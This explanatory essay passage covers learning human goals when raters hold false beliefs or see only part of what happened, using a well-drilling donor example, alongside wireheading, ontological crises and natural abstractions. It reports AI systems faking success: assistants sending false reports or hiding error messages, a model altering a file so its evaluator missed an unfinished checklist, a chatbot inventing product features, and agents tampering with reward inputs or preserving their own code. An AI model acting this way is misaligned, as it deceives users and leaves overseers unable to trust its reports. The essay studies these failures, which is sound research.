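Joint inference mostly makes the learner less confident about what Ines wants. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether she cares only about the well or only about the report, and assigns a 10 per cent chance that she believes C is an honest contractor who succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With the same choice formula as before (β = 10), her first two hires of C raise the odds that she cares only about the report to about 13 to 1. For a learner that was certain she knew C's record, those odds were nearly 90,000 to 1.

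Changing what Ines believes can correct the error, but more hires of C can't, since a donor who wants good reports would keep hiring C too. If someone shows her C's true record and she believes it, each later hire of A favours the well by a factor of 3.7, and after three of them the odds are nearly 4 to 1 that the report isn't what she wants. (The learner still can't tell from these choices whether she cares about the well itself or her confidence in it.) The learner reaches this answer only because it gave some probability to her being misinformed; no choice of hers could have raised that probability from zero.

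### Separating goals from expectations

Listing every false belief a person might hold is practical on a small map and hopeless in most of life. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid the list. Their raters compare short clips of behaviour, and the model summarises all of a rater's beliefs about the future in one number for each state in which a clip can end. The rater gives a clip of *T* steps the score

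*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) + *V*(*s*ₜ), with *t* = *T*.

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and it expresses her goal. *V* is what she expects to follow once the clip stops, whether or not she is right. The bigger the gap between two clips' scores, the more reliably she picks the higher-scoring clip.

Standard RLHF leaves out *V*, which can make sensible choices look strange. Suppose a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step towards the left-hand wall, and clip B shows two steps along the ordinary route to the treasure. Clip A has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would prefer B because it makes progress. A rater who believes that the robot can pass through the wall and come out beside the treasure would prefer A. An earlier method scored each move against the best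 one available. If a learner using that method assumes the rater knows the robot can't pass through the wall, it infers that she wants the robot to be at the wall. With *V* in the formula, the learner can attribute her choice to a mistakenly high expectation at the wall and still infer that the treasure is her goal.

The two parts can be separated because *V* cancels when both clips end in the same state, so those comparisons depend only on *r*. Comparisons between clips with different endings then reveal *V*. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there, one of whom thought the robot could move through walls. The raters often disagreed about clips, but the learner recovered the same goal from both. With clips that ended in different places, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error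 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning slowed when the raters' expectations had more influence on their choices, and comparing clips with the same ending largely solved that problem.

The method also works for raters who ignore the future, because their choices fit a *V* that is zero everywhere. It fails for raters who judge each move by how far it falls short of the best move, if they are wrong about which move is best. Using the method therefore requires knowing how people judge clips, though it no longer requires knowing what they believe.

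The model also works only if raters see what happens in the clip. If Ines watches C's crew at work and wrongly expects water next month, *V* can account for her false expectation. But if the clip ends with a dry well that she takes for a working one, her approval is counted as approval of the dry well. Marklund and Van Roy leave this problem open and suggest combining their model with the work of Lang and colleagues on raters who see only part of what happened.

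### How RLHF learns from a partial view

In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, *s* is a whole sequence of states that an AI system produces, and the rater receives only the signal *o*. Let G(*s*) be the return, meaning the total value of the sequence by her own standards. Like Ruth, she can only average it over her belief B(*s*|*o*):

estimate(*o*) = Σ B(*s*|*o*) × G(*s*).

She prefers *o* to another signal *o*′ with probability σ(β × [estimate(*o*) − estimate(*o*′)]), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Standard RLHF interprets the same choice as if its probability were σ(β × [G(*s*) − G(*s*′)]). It therefore credits each sequence with the estimate that the rater formed from its signal. If each sequence always produces the same signal, then with unlimited comparisons the learned return is

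G_obs(*s*) = estimate(*o*), where *o* is the signal that *s* produces,

up to an added constant that makes no difference to behaviour. Training then maximises the average of G_obs, which measures how good the work looks to her.

Suppose an assistant manages Ines's next well, and she values a working well at 1 and a dry one at 0. It can hire the best crew and truthfully tell her in a note whether the well works. It can hire a cheap crew and tell her in a note that the well works, whether or not it does. Or it can spend part of the drilling budget on a film of running water, send her the film if the well works, and admit failure if it doesn't. If Ines gets only a note reporting success, she is 85 per cent confident that the well works. If she sees the film or reads an admission of failure, she is certain of the result.

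| What the assistant does | Chance the well works | Ines's average rating | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best crew, truthful note | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cheap crew, note always claims success | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.045 |
| Smaller drilling budget, film | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use definitions from Lang and colleagues. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. In every row, the average rating equals the true average plus the overestimate minus the underestimate. For the cheap crew this is 0.30 + 0.595 − 0.045 = 0.85.

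RLHF picks the cheap crew. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning behaviour that raises both the average rating and the average overestimate, compared with the best available behaviour. If the assistant couldn't send false notes, RLHF would pick the film, because 0.70 is higher than 0.68. That would be overjustification, which lowers the average underestimate but makes the real outcome worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next step.

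They prove that whenever the behaviour RLHF favours differs from the truly best behaviour, and neither would pass for the other, the favoured behaviour must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the identity in the table. The favoured behaviour has a higher rating but a lower true value than the best one, so its overestimate must be higher or its underestimate lower. Both can happen at once, as they do with the cheap crew.

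Ines can't solve this problem by being less trusting. Let *b* be her confidence after a bare note that claims success. The truthful note gets an average rating of 0.8*b*, the dishonest one *b*, and the film 0.70. If *b* is above 0.7, the assistant deceives her, and if it is below 0.7, the assistant spends drilling money on film. The combination of the best crew and a truthful note never gets the highest rating. It would if she knew exactly what the assistant does and reasoned perfectly, because Lang and colleagues show that the average rating would then equal the average true value.

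### Apparent success in experiments

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several experiments in which models learned to appear successful. In 2017, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it had only placed itself between the ball and the camera. Denison and colleagues (2024) recorded a language model that altered a file without its simulated evaluator noticing, so that an unfinished checklist looked complete. Wen and colleagues (2024) had people with limited time or competence judge models' answers and programs, and the models led them to overrate the work.

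Preference learning can lead to bad outcomes even when raters have a complete view. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on more than 52,000 comparisons by simulated raters who saw everything relevant. The models also received all the information they needed, and they predicted new comparisons very well, but robots trained on them did badly.

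| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. On those examples, this rule worked almost as well as rewarding closeness, but the robot could follow it by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

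Tien and colleagues also found that missing information can make such errors worse, but in their set-up the learner lacked information that the rater had, whereas Ines lacks information that the learner has. In both cases, predicting the rater's choices well is weak evidence that a model has found what the rater wants, because optimisation takes the system into situations that the comparisons never covered.

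### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

If a learner were given Ines's beliefs after each signal, it could treat each of her ratings as a rating of the outcome she had in mind. When she approves of a note that hides a dry well, the learner would count this as approval of a working well. It could then infer what she values even when her beliefs are false.

Even then, her ratings may not determine her goal. Let *x* be the value to her of a working well that a bare note reports, and *y* the value of a dry well that a bare note reports as working. Her rating of the note gives only the average, 0.85*x* + 0.15*y* = 0.85. Her true values, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, fit this equation, but so do *x* = 0.7 and *y* = 1.7. If the second pair were correct, an assistant would do best by hiding a dry well from her.

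The learner can resolve the ambiguity if it also knows that she values a well the same however she hears about it. Her rating of the film then shows that a working well is worth 1, and her rating of an admitted failure shows that a dry one is worth 0. More generally, Lang and colleagues show that her choices determine G up to a constant if every nonzero change to G has a nonzero average under her beliefs for at least one signal. This condition applies only to changes that some reward function over states could produce, so assumptions about the form of the reward can remove ambiguity.

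Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their software installation examples, using simulated raters and giving the learner the raters' exact beliefs. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four. The corrected method learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because, under their theory, the ratings left the goal ambiguous. In the fourth, the assistant still hid error messages.

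Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability, because no real rater holds a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Each feature of an output has a true strength and a strength the rater believes it has. Her rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature.

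In one of their examples, a rater overlooks a vulnerability in a valid piece of code. If she never notices a vulnerability in anything else she rates, her ratings don't show whether she likes or dislikes vulnerabilities, and a learner could end up rewarding them. Suppose instead that she also rates a second piece of code with the same features and notices its vulnerability. If she rates the first piece 2 and the second −3 (the numbers are invented), a vulnerability must be worth −5 to her. The learner can then lower the first piece's score to −3, even though she approved of it.

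So the rater only has to catch each kind of fault sometimes, but the learner has to know when she did. Code reviewers might sometimes catch each common kind of bug, but a fault that no human reviewer ever recognises doesn't affect the ratings. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill the gap. In another example from Lang and Forré, a child never rates a scary story, but the learner knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, so it can infer how much she likes scariness from her ratings of moral lessons.

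The learner also has to get her beliefs nearly right. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ratings leave no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But how small is small enough depends on how much her beliefs vary between signals. Suppose Ines rates only two kinds of bare report, one from an engineer and one from a local official. She is 85 per cent confident in a well that the engineer vouches for and 80 per cent confident if it is the official, so she rates the reports 0.85 and 0.80. The learner knows the first figure but thinks the second is 90 per cent. It has to solve

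0.85*x* + 0.15*y* = 0.85 and 0.90*x* + 0.10*y* = 0.80.

The only solution is *x* = 0.7 and *y* = 1.7. The learner assumes that she trusts the official more, but she likes the official's reports less, so it infers that she would rather have a dry well. It gets her preference backwards because it is wrong about one belief by ten percentage points.

The same mistake does little harm when her beliefs after the two reports differ widely. If she is 95 per cent confident after one report and 10 per cent after the other, and the learner mistakes the 10 for 20, it infers values of about 1.01 for a working well and −0.13 for a dry one. A designer using this method should therefore collect ratings of some outputs that the rater understands almost completely, instead of many that leave her about equally unsure. Beliefs also vary from rater to rater, so one table of average beliefs could be wrong about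 nearly everybody.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody will specify a rater's beliefs exactly, so they propose a looser requirement. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce every combination of goals and ratings that the true one allows. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can recover the return without finding the true model. But a more general model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. A model broad enough to include the rater's real beliefs may therefore leave the learner unable to infer what she wants from her ratings.

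Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a large AI model, whose internal representations would supply the features. To imitate the rater's blind spots, a developer could instruct the model to think "like a typical human evaluator", fine-tune it, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments on it. Changing a model's instructions may change its answers without changing what it represents internally. An earlier version may also miss different things than a human does, and the error about the official shows how much damage that could do. The proposal also requires a translation from the model's features to the rater's own concepts.

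### Feedback after the consequences are known

A developer can wait to ask for a rating until the rater is better informed, instead of working out what the rater wrongly believes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets her needs, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing this. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

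In the main experiment, a shopper needs a particular feature, such as an 8K television screen, and asks the chatbot about three products. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product she buys lacks the feature. If it has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A language model served as the evaluator during training. When trained on immediate feedback, a small Llama 2 chatbot reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' utility was −0.71. When trained on hindsight feedback, it reached a satisfaction rating of 0.41, and utility was 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

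Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
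| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, which shows how little an immediate rating can reveal. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when the truth comes out soon and is easy to recognise. The study used small models, scripted replies and imaginary purchases, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for real shoppers. People who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that wrongly told them nothing was suitable would not have been rated lower for it.

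The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with the small chatbot's own underlying model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the evaluator sees further ahead, because less remains unseen. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before and rewards range from 0 to 1, the remaining error is at most about 1.1 after 20 further steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof doesn't cover facts that stay hidden however long the evaluator watches.

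Ines's well could be such a fact. If a simulated inspection shows her how each project turns out, she will rate the truthful note 0.80 on average, the film 0.70 and the cheap crew 0.30, which is the right order. But the simulator needs an accurate estimate of how often the cheap crew finds water. If it was trained on the crew's reports, it will show her working wells nearly every time, and the assistant will keep hiring the cheap crew without having to deceive anyone. An occasional real inspection could correct the simulator. A simulator built to show Ruth whether Martin loves her couldn't be corrected this way, because no later event will reveal the answer.

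## Setting a goal over things the person cannot observe

Suppose a learner has established that Ines cares about the well and not about reports of it. It still has to turn "a working well" into a goal it can compute. The phrase describes something in Ines's picture of the world, and the learner's picture may not divide things up in the same way.

Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* is named after this difficulty. He argues that people mostly value latent variables, things they infer and never observe directly. Ines infers from the light reaching her eye that there is a tree, or that the man smiling at her is happy. Her utility function is a function of these inferred variables in her own model. Yet she wants the man to be happy, not just to seem happy to her. A machine meant to help her has to work out what her idea of his happiness refers to in the world, and some ideas refer to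 nothing. Wentworth imagines a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Persuading her that they are happy would not give her what she wants, but if there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would.

In another of his examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country she seldom hears about. None of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. She is in the same position as the raters who never saw the hidden error message. In a few other worlds, she notices mass graves in pictures of news broadcasts, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

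She could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, but Wentworth thinks this would work only for an ideal reasoner. A real person can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and her model of the world may be wrong. Her model may also leave out some actions entirely, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering.

### Her model or the machine's

Let H be Ines's model of the world, *x* the latent variables in it and *u*(*x*) her utility. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the person is a perfect Bayesian, so Ines picks the action with the highest expected utility under H, written E_H[*u*(*x*)]. A helper with a better model, A, would prefer to maximise E_A[*u*(*x*)], using A's predictions instead. But that expression is defined only if *x* appears in A.

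Suppose Ines recognises two kinds of well, those that give clear water and those that are dry. The assistant's model also contains arsenic, which nobody can see or taste. The assistant can pay for a shallow well or a deep one, and A gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Clean water | Clear but poisoned water | No water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow well | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
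| Deep well | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

With Ines's model, the assistant counts every well with clear water as a success, so it drills the shallow well, which is worth 0.90 against 0.80 for the alternative. To use its own model, the assistant needs a value *y* for clear but poisoned water. The shallow well is then worth 0.45 + 0.45*y*, which is more than 0.80 only if *y* is above about 0.78. Ines's utility function doesn't specify *y*. Most of us would set *y* to zero or lower because we know what people want wells for, but that knowledge isn't in H or *u*.

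### Why a reward signal does not help

A designer could avoid mentioning wells by giving the machine a numerical reward signal and telling it to maximise the total. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that changes in the machine's theory of the world do not affect this goal, because the set of inputs the machine can receive stays the same. He still finds the goal unsatisfactory, because the designer cares about changes in the world and the reward is only a proxy for them.

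In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau show how badly the proxy can fail. They add a "delusion box" to the machine's surroundings. The world produces an observation *o*ₑ, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the machine receives *d*(*o*ₑ). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the machine can reprogram *d* as part of any action. The box stands for any shortcut a machine could use to control its own inputs, such as tampering with the hardware that issues its reward. Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of ideal agent.

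| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

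They argue that a reward-seeking agent will try to use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p*, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes the agent earns the full reward whenever there is no box. Trying to use the box is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 91 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can become as sure as it likes by exploring.

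It takes less to make the goal-seeking agent use the box, because Ring and Orseau halve the value of success with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three, the agent uses the box once *p* is above 1/128. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for observations that it wrote itself, since it learns nothing from them about the world outside the box, but few designers want a machine that seeks only knowledge.

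This behaviour is a form of wireheading, which means manipulating a signal of success instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. A reward-seeking agent resembles someone who values only signals and accepts Nozick's machine, but it needs to change only its reward and can go on receiving accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. Under the conditions they set, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the agent survives to run it.

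### Utility computed over an inferred world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining a machine's goal over the world it infers from its observations rather than over the observations themselves. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He judges their happiness from his mental model, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model inaccurate.

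The machine first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the hidden states *z* that the model allows:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z*|*h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*).

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three switches. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite its own readings, which is a simple delusion box. The third switch always copies the earlier position of one of the visible switches, so an agent that keeps watching can guess right every time. One of the visible switches breaks its usual pattern in 1 per cent of steps. If the agent overwrites its readings, it misses these breaks, and after a hundred steps its guesses are right only about 66 per cent of the time. It therefore leaves its readings alone.

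The same reasoning would stop an assistant that cared about Ines's well from faking its own evidence. If it faked a film of running water, the film wouldn't raise its estimate that the well works, just as Ines can't expect to fool herself. But Hibbard's agent avoids the box only because it can use what it sees. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on looking.

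A machine could also corrupt the goal itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the inputs to a reward function, as the delusion box does, from tampering with the function. Hibbard proves under some standard assumptions that his agents would not choose to change their utility functions. His short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) explains the idea with his own refusal to become a methamphetamine addict. His model predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now.

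The repair removes an incentive to cheat, but the designer still has to say which part of the inferred world the goal is about. The machine learns its model after the designer has written the goal, so the goal has to begin as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The machine later matches this description to something in its model. The description may match nothing or several things. For example, "a working well" would match two states in the assistant's model, one with arsenic and one without. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, and leaves the method of matching to other research.

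The repair also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard considers this a simpler failure than wireheading, and he is right that every agent needs a decent model. But his two worked examples are tiny, and he acknowledges they don't prove that a broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves.

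### When the picture of the world changes

Even a description that matches something in the machine's model today may fail when the machine's theories improve. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose an engineer tells a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, and the goal may no longer refer to anything in it.

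De Blanc builds a map φ from each state in the new model to states in the old one. The machine values a new state using the values of the old states it corresponds to. A computer searches for maps in both directions so that each model, translated into the other, predicts sensor readings and the effects of actions as accurately as possible.

He tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best result from ten runs of the search, φ matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and splits the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

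The map gives a stranger answer if the agent originally wanted to stand in the second position from the left. The new second position is then worth 1 and the new middle position 0.503, although nobody decided that standing in the middle was about half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones.

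It also has a problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. Ines's old model has wells with clear water and dry wells. If the only observations are of what comes out of the pump, a poisoned well looks like a clean one, so the best map pairs both with wells with clear water. The assistant then drills the shallow well. The two models correspond as closely as they can, but Ines would be horrified by the result.

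Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name of the problem, objects to imposing any such translation from outside. He argues that people also have preferences about how their values should carry over into a new picture of the world. One of his examples is depression. Ines may think of it as a single hidden condition, while a machine's model contains only a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. The machine should neither aim to convince her that the depression has gone nor fall back on her cruder model.

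Demski suggests that the machine should use models that, in people's own judgment, track what they care about. Ines can believe that an outstanding psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, and could come to believe the same of a machine. The standard is whether she would expect the machine's estimates to be accurate. If the standard were agreement with her own estimates, the machine could meet it by misleading her. In the case of the wells, she would presumably trust a chemist's test for arsenic over her own eyes, so the assistant should use the test and drill deep.

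People believe many false things, and a machine that had to respect those beliefs would act on them. To avoid this, Demski proposes that the machine use the beliefs people would endorse, not those their behaviour reveals. Ines loses nothing by this rule if she would trust the machine's model after examining how the machine learned it. If she wouldn't trust it, the machine's plans are dangerous from her point of view, even if the machine shares her values exactly.

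Belief in ghosts is a harder case on this view, because a person's other values may depend on it. Someone who lights incense for ghosts once a year could learn that there are none and lose little. But for someone who tells the truth and looks after her family because she believes her ancestors are watching, the discovery would affect almost everything she values. She might not trust her first reaction, and would want time to think. Demski's proposal then depends on what she would conclude after reflection, which is itself hard to define.

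### Rewards that an experiment could measure

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy tries to avoid translating between models by describing rewards in terms of actions and observations, which all the models share. Her first example is similar to that of Ines: Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, and usually never sees the result.

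Kosoy starts by showing that a machine can't learn to pursue some unseen rewards. Suppose one of two buttons makes the ghosts happy, and nothing the machine ever observes reveals which. The best policy is to keep pressing that button, but no amount of experience will help the machine find it. Kosoy therefore requires that two states carry the same reward if they would produce the same observations whatever the machine did. She uses the term *instrumental state* for a state described by what the machine would observe under every possible course of action. The reward for an even chance of two such states must also be the average of their rewards.

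Kosoy then proves that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average. The experiment can interfere with the goal. In her illustration, a machine is rewarded when paperclips exist inside a closed box. It shapes scrap metal with levers on the outside and can open a shutter to look in, but opening the shutter makes the tools thrash about and ruins the metal. So it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and leave the paperclips unseen. She also proves a limit on how much worse a learning machine does than one that knew its environment from the start, under further conditions, including that no mistake is irreversible and that the experiments don't take too long.

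Mainstream reinforcement learning researchers have studied a related problem, in which the machine can't always observe its reward (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024, *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*).

Kosoy's condition fits the well, because an engineer could inspect it. Whether it fits Ruth's marriage depends on what a machine could find out. If Martin's pretence would survive every possible test, the marriage with love and the one without are the same instrumental state. Kosoy's theory then has to give them the same reward, which rules out Ruth's preference. If a diary or a brain scan could expose him, her preference is allowed, although testing a husband's love may damage it, as the shutter damages the paperclips.

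The theory also has trouble with what happens after the machine stops observing. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that blocks a bullet with its own body. If the robot's destruction ends its observations, all later outcomes count as one state with one fixed reward, whether the person it guarded escapes or dies. A mother writing a will cares about this kind of difference. Kosoy discusses ways around the problem but leaves them for later work. She also leaves open how to turn a goal written in one person's model into a reward of the right kind, so the assistant would still need someone to decide which experiment measures whether a well works.

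### Do different minds share the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth hopes they do, because some patterns, which he calls natural abstractions, are useful to anyone who has to predict the world. An alien who examined one tree would learn something about others, so it would have a reason to form a concept of trees.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this has to happen. Two observers make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each observer's variables must account for everything that links the two parts. A variable Λ in the first observer's model is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

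- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: an observer could work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. A sample from either end of the container is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the exact motion of the molecules at one end is almost no help in predicting their motion at the other.

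If Λ is a natural latent, the second observer can always compute it from their own variables. Both *X*₁ and *X*₂ contain the information about Λ, so it is part of what links *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the second observer's variables must contain everything that links the two. No weaker condition guarantees this. The second observer might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as the hidden variable, so the first can be sure that the second can compute Λ only if it can be computed from each of *X*₁ and *X*₂ alone.

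The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then repeats this with the same coin. Given the second batch of flips, the average uncertainty about which side won in the first is 0.058 bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can tell which side came up more often, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

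Whether Ines's well gives water could come close to being a natural latent over the queue at the pump and the vegetable plots nearby, since each would show it and they may have little else in common. Martin's love is not a natural latent over anything Ruth observes, because under a perfect pretence none of it reveals whether he loves her. His attentive manner comes much closer, since one week with him shows it as well as another. So if the two parts of the world come from Ruth's experience, the guarantee fits the apparent outcome better than the real one. Love could still be a natural latent over other things, such as what Martin writes in a diary and what he tells his brother. A machine could share the concept if it modelled those parts of the world in addition to the ones Ruth sees.

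Wentworth and Lorell point out that people learn new words from a handful of examples and that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. This is good evidence that minds share many concepts, but it doesn't show which ones. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an online post by someone studying the theory, complains that the theory's examples are usually gases, dogs and trees, and rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. In the comments, one reader doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction, since stools and aeroplane seats share a use more than a structure. Another asks whether honesty would make sense to a superintelligent machine. People who put out poisoned bait for ants don't think of themselves as lying to the ants, and a machine might see its dealings with people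 the same way.

The post's author replies that convergence is an empirical claim that people will eventually learn how to test. The effort so far is small, equivalent to one to ten full-time researchers according to *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research.

### Knowing what the words mean

Large language models make part of this worry seem outdated. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can explain what a working well is, why arsenic matters and what people believe about ghosts. If a machine can already translate Ines's words into its own concepts, we could apparently tell it what she wants.

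This is a good answer to one side of Wentworth's dilemma. A model trained on human text likely has the concept of a well, and it would probably fill in the missing value *y* much as Ines would. But Wentworth replies that a machine has to understand what she means and also aim at it. Contractor C knows what Ines means by a working well and still sends her false reports. An assistant could likewise use its understanding of her words to predict what she will approve of, and RLHF would reward it, as it did when the assistant hired the cheap crew.

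Some of the disagreement is about what the problem includes. Language models seem to have gone a long way towards solving one part, which is finding the concept in the machine's model that matches a human one. But most of the work remains if the problem also includes building a training signal or a program that refers to that concept and nothing else.

Wentworth's current plan, described in his annual research account *The Plan*, addresses the second task directly. He hopes to understand a machine's internal concepts well enough to find a good target among them, then redirect the machine's planning towards it. That requires a way to pick out one concept inside a network and act on it without disturbing others.

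Recent tests suggest that making a machine pursue a concept is harder than detecting the concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) uses known concepts to examine methods that break a network's activity into separate features. Each feature usually responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. But when the researchers adjusted a feature, they often changed several concepts at once, even in idealised settings. A feature that responds only to "the well works" could still be a poor way to make a machine pursue working wells.

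Researchers also disagree about what such tests should look for. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked the same question about animals and infants, and that fluent language doesn't settle it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages are inadequate for describing what goes on inside models, and proposes inventing new words for the concepts found there. If so, a concept that seems to match "loves her" might apply to different cases in ways that no ordinary word would reveal.

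Developers could instead rely on the character a language model acquires in training, hoping that a model that behaves like a decent person will also pursue what decent people mean. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) objects that the training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its character would behave, and the result might not match what humanity would want on reflection.

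A useful test for Ruth's case would be more specific than any of these. Researchers would change a model's internal estimate of whether Martin loves her, keep its estimate of how he appears to her the same, and see whether its plans for helping her change.

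## Asking people what they want instead of watching what they choose

Ines can't choose between a working well and a dry one while believing the same thing about both, because knowing which one she had picked would change her belief. But a researcher can ask whether she would prefer the well to work or to be dry if she never heard about it either way. If she prefers that it work, she must care about something besides her own belief, which no number of choices between contractors could have shown.

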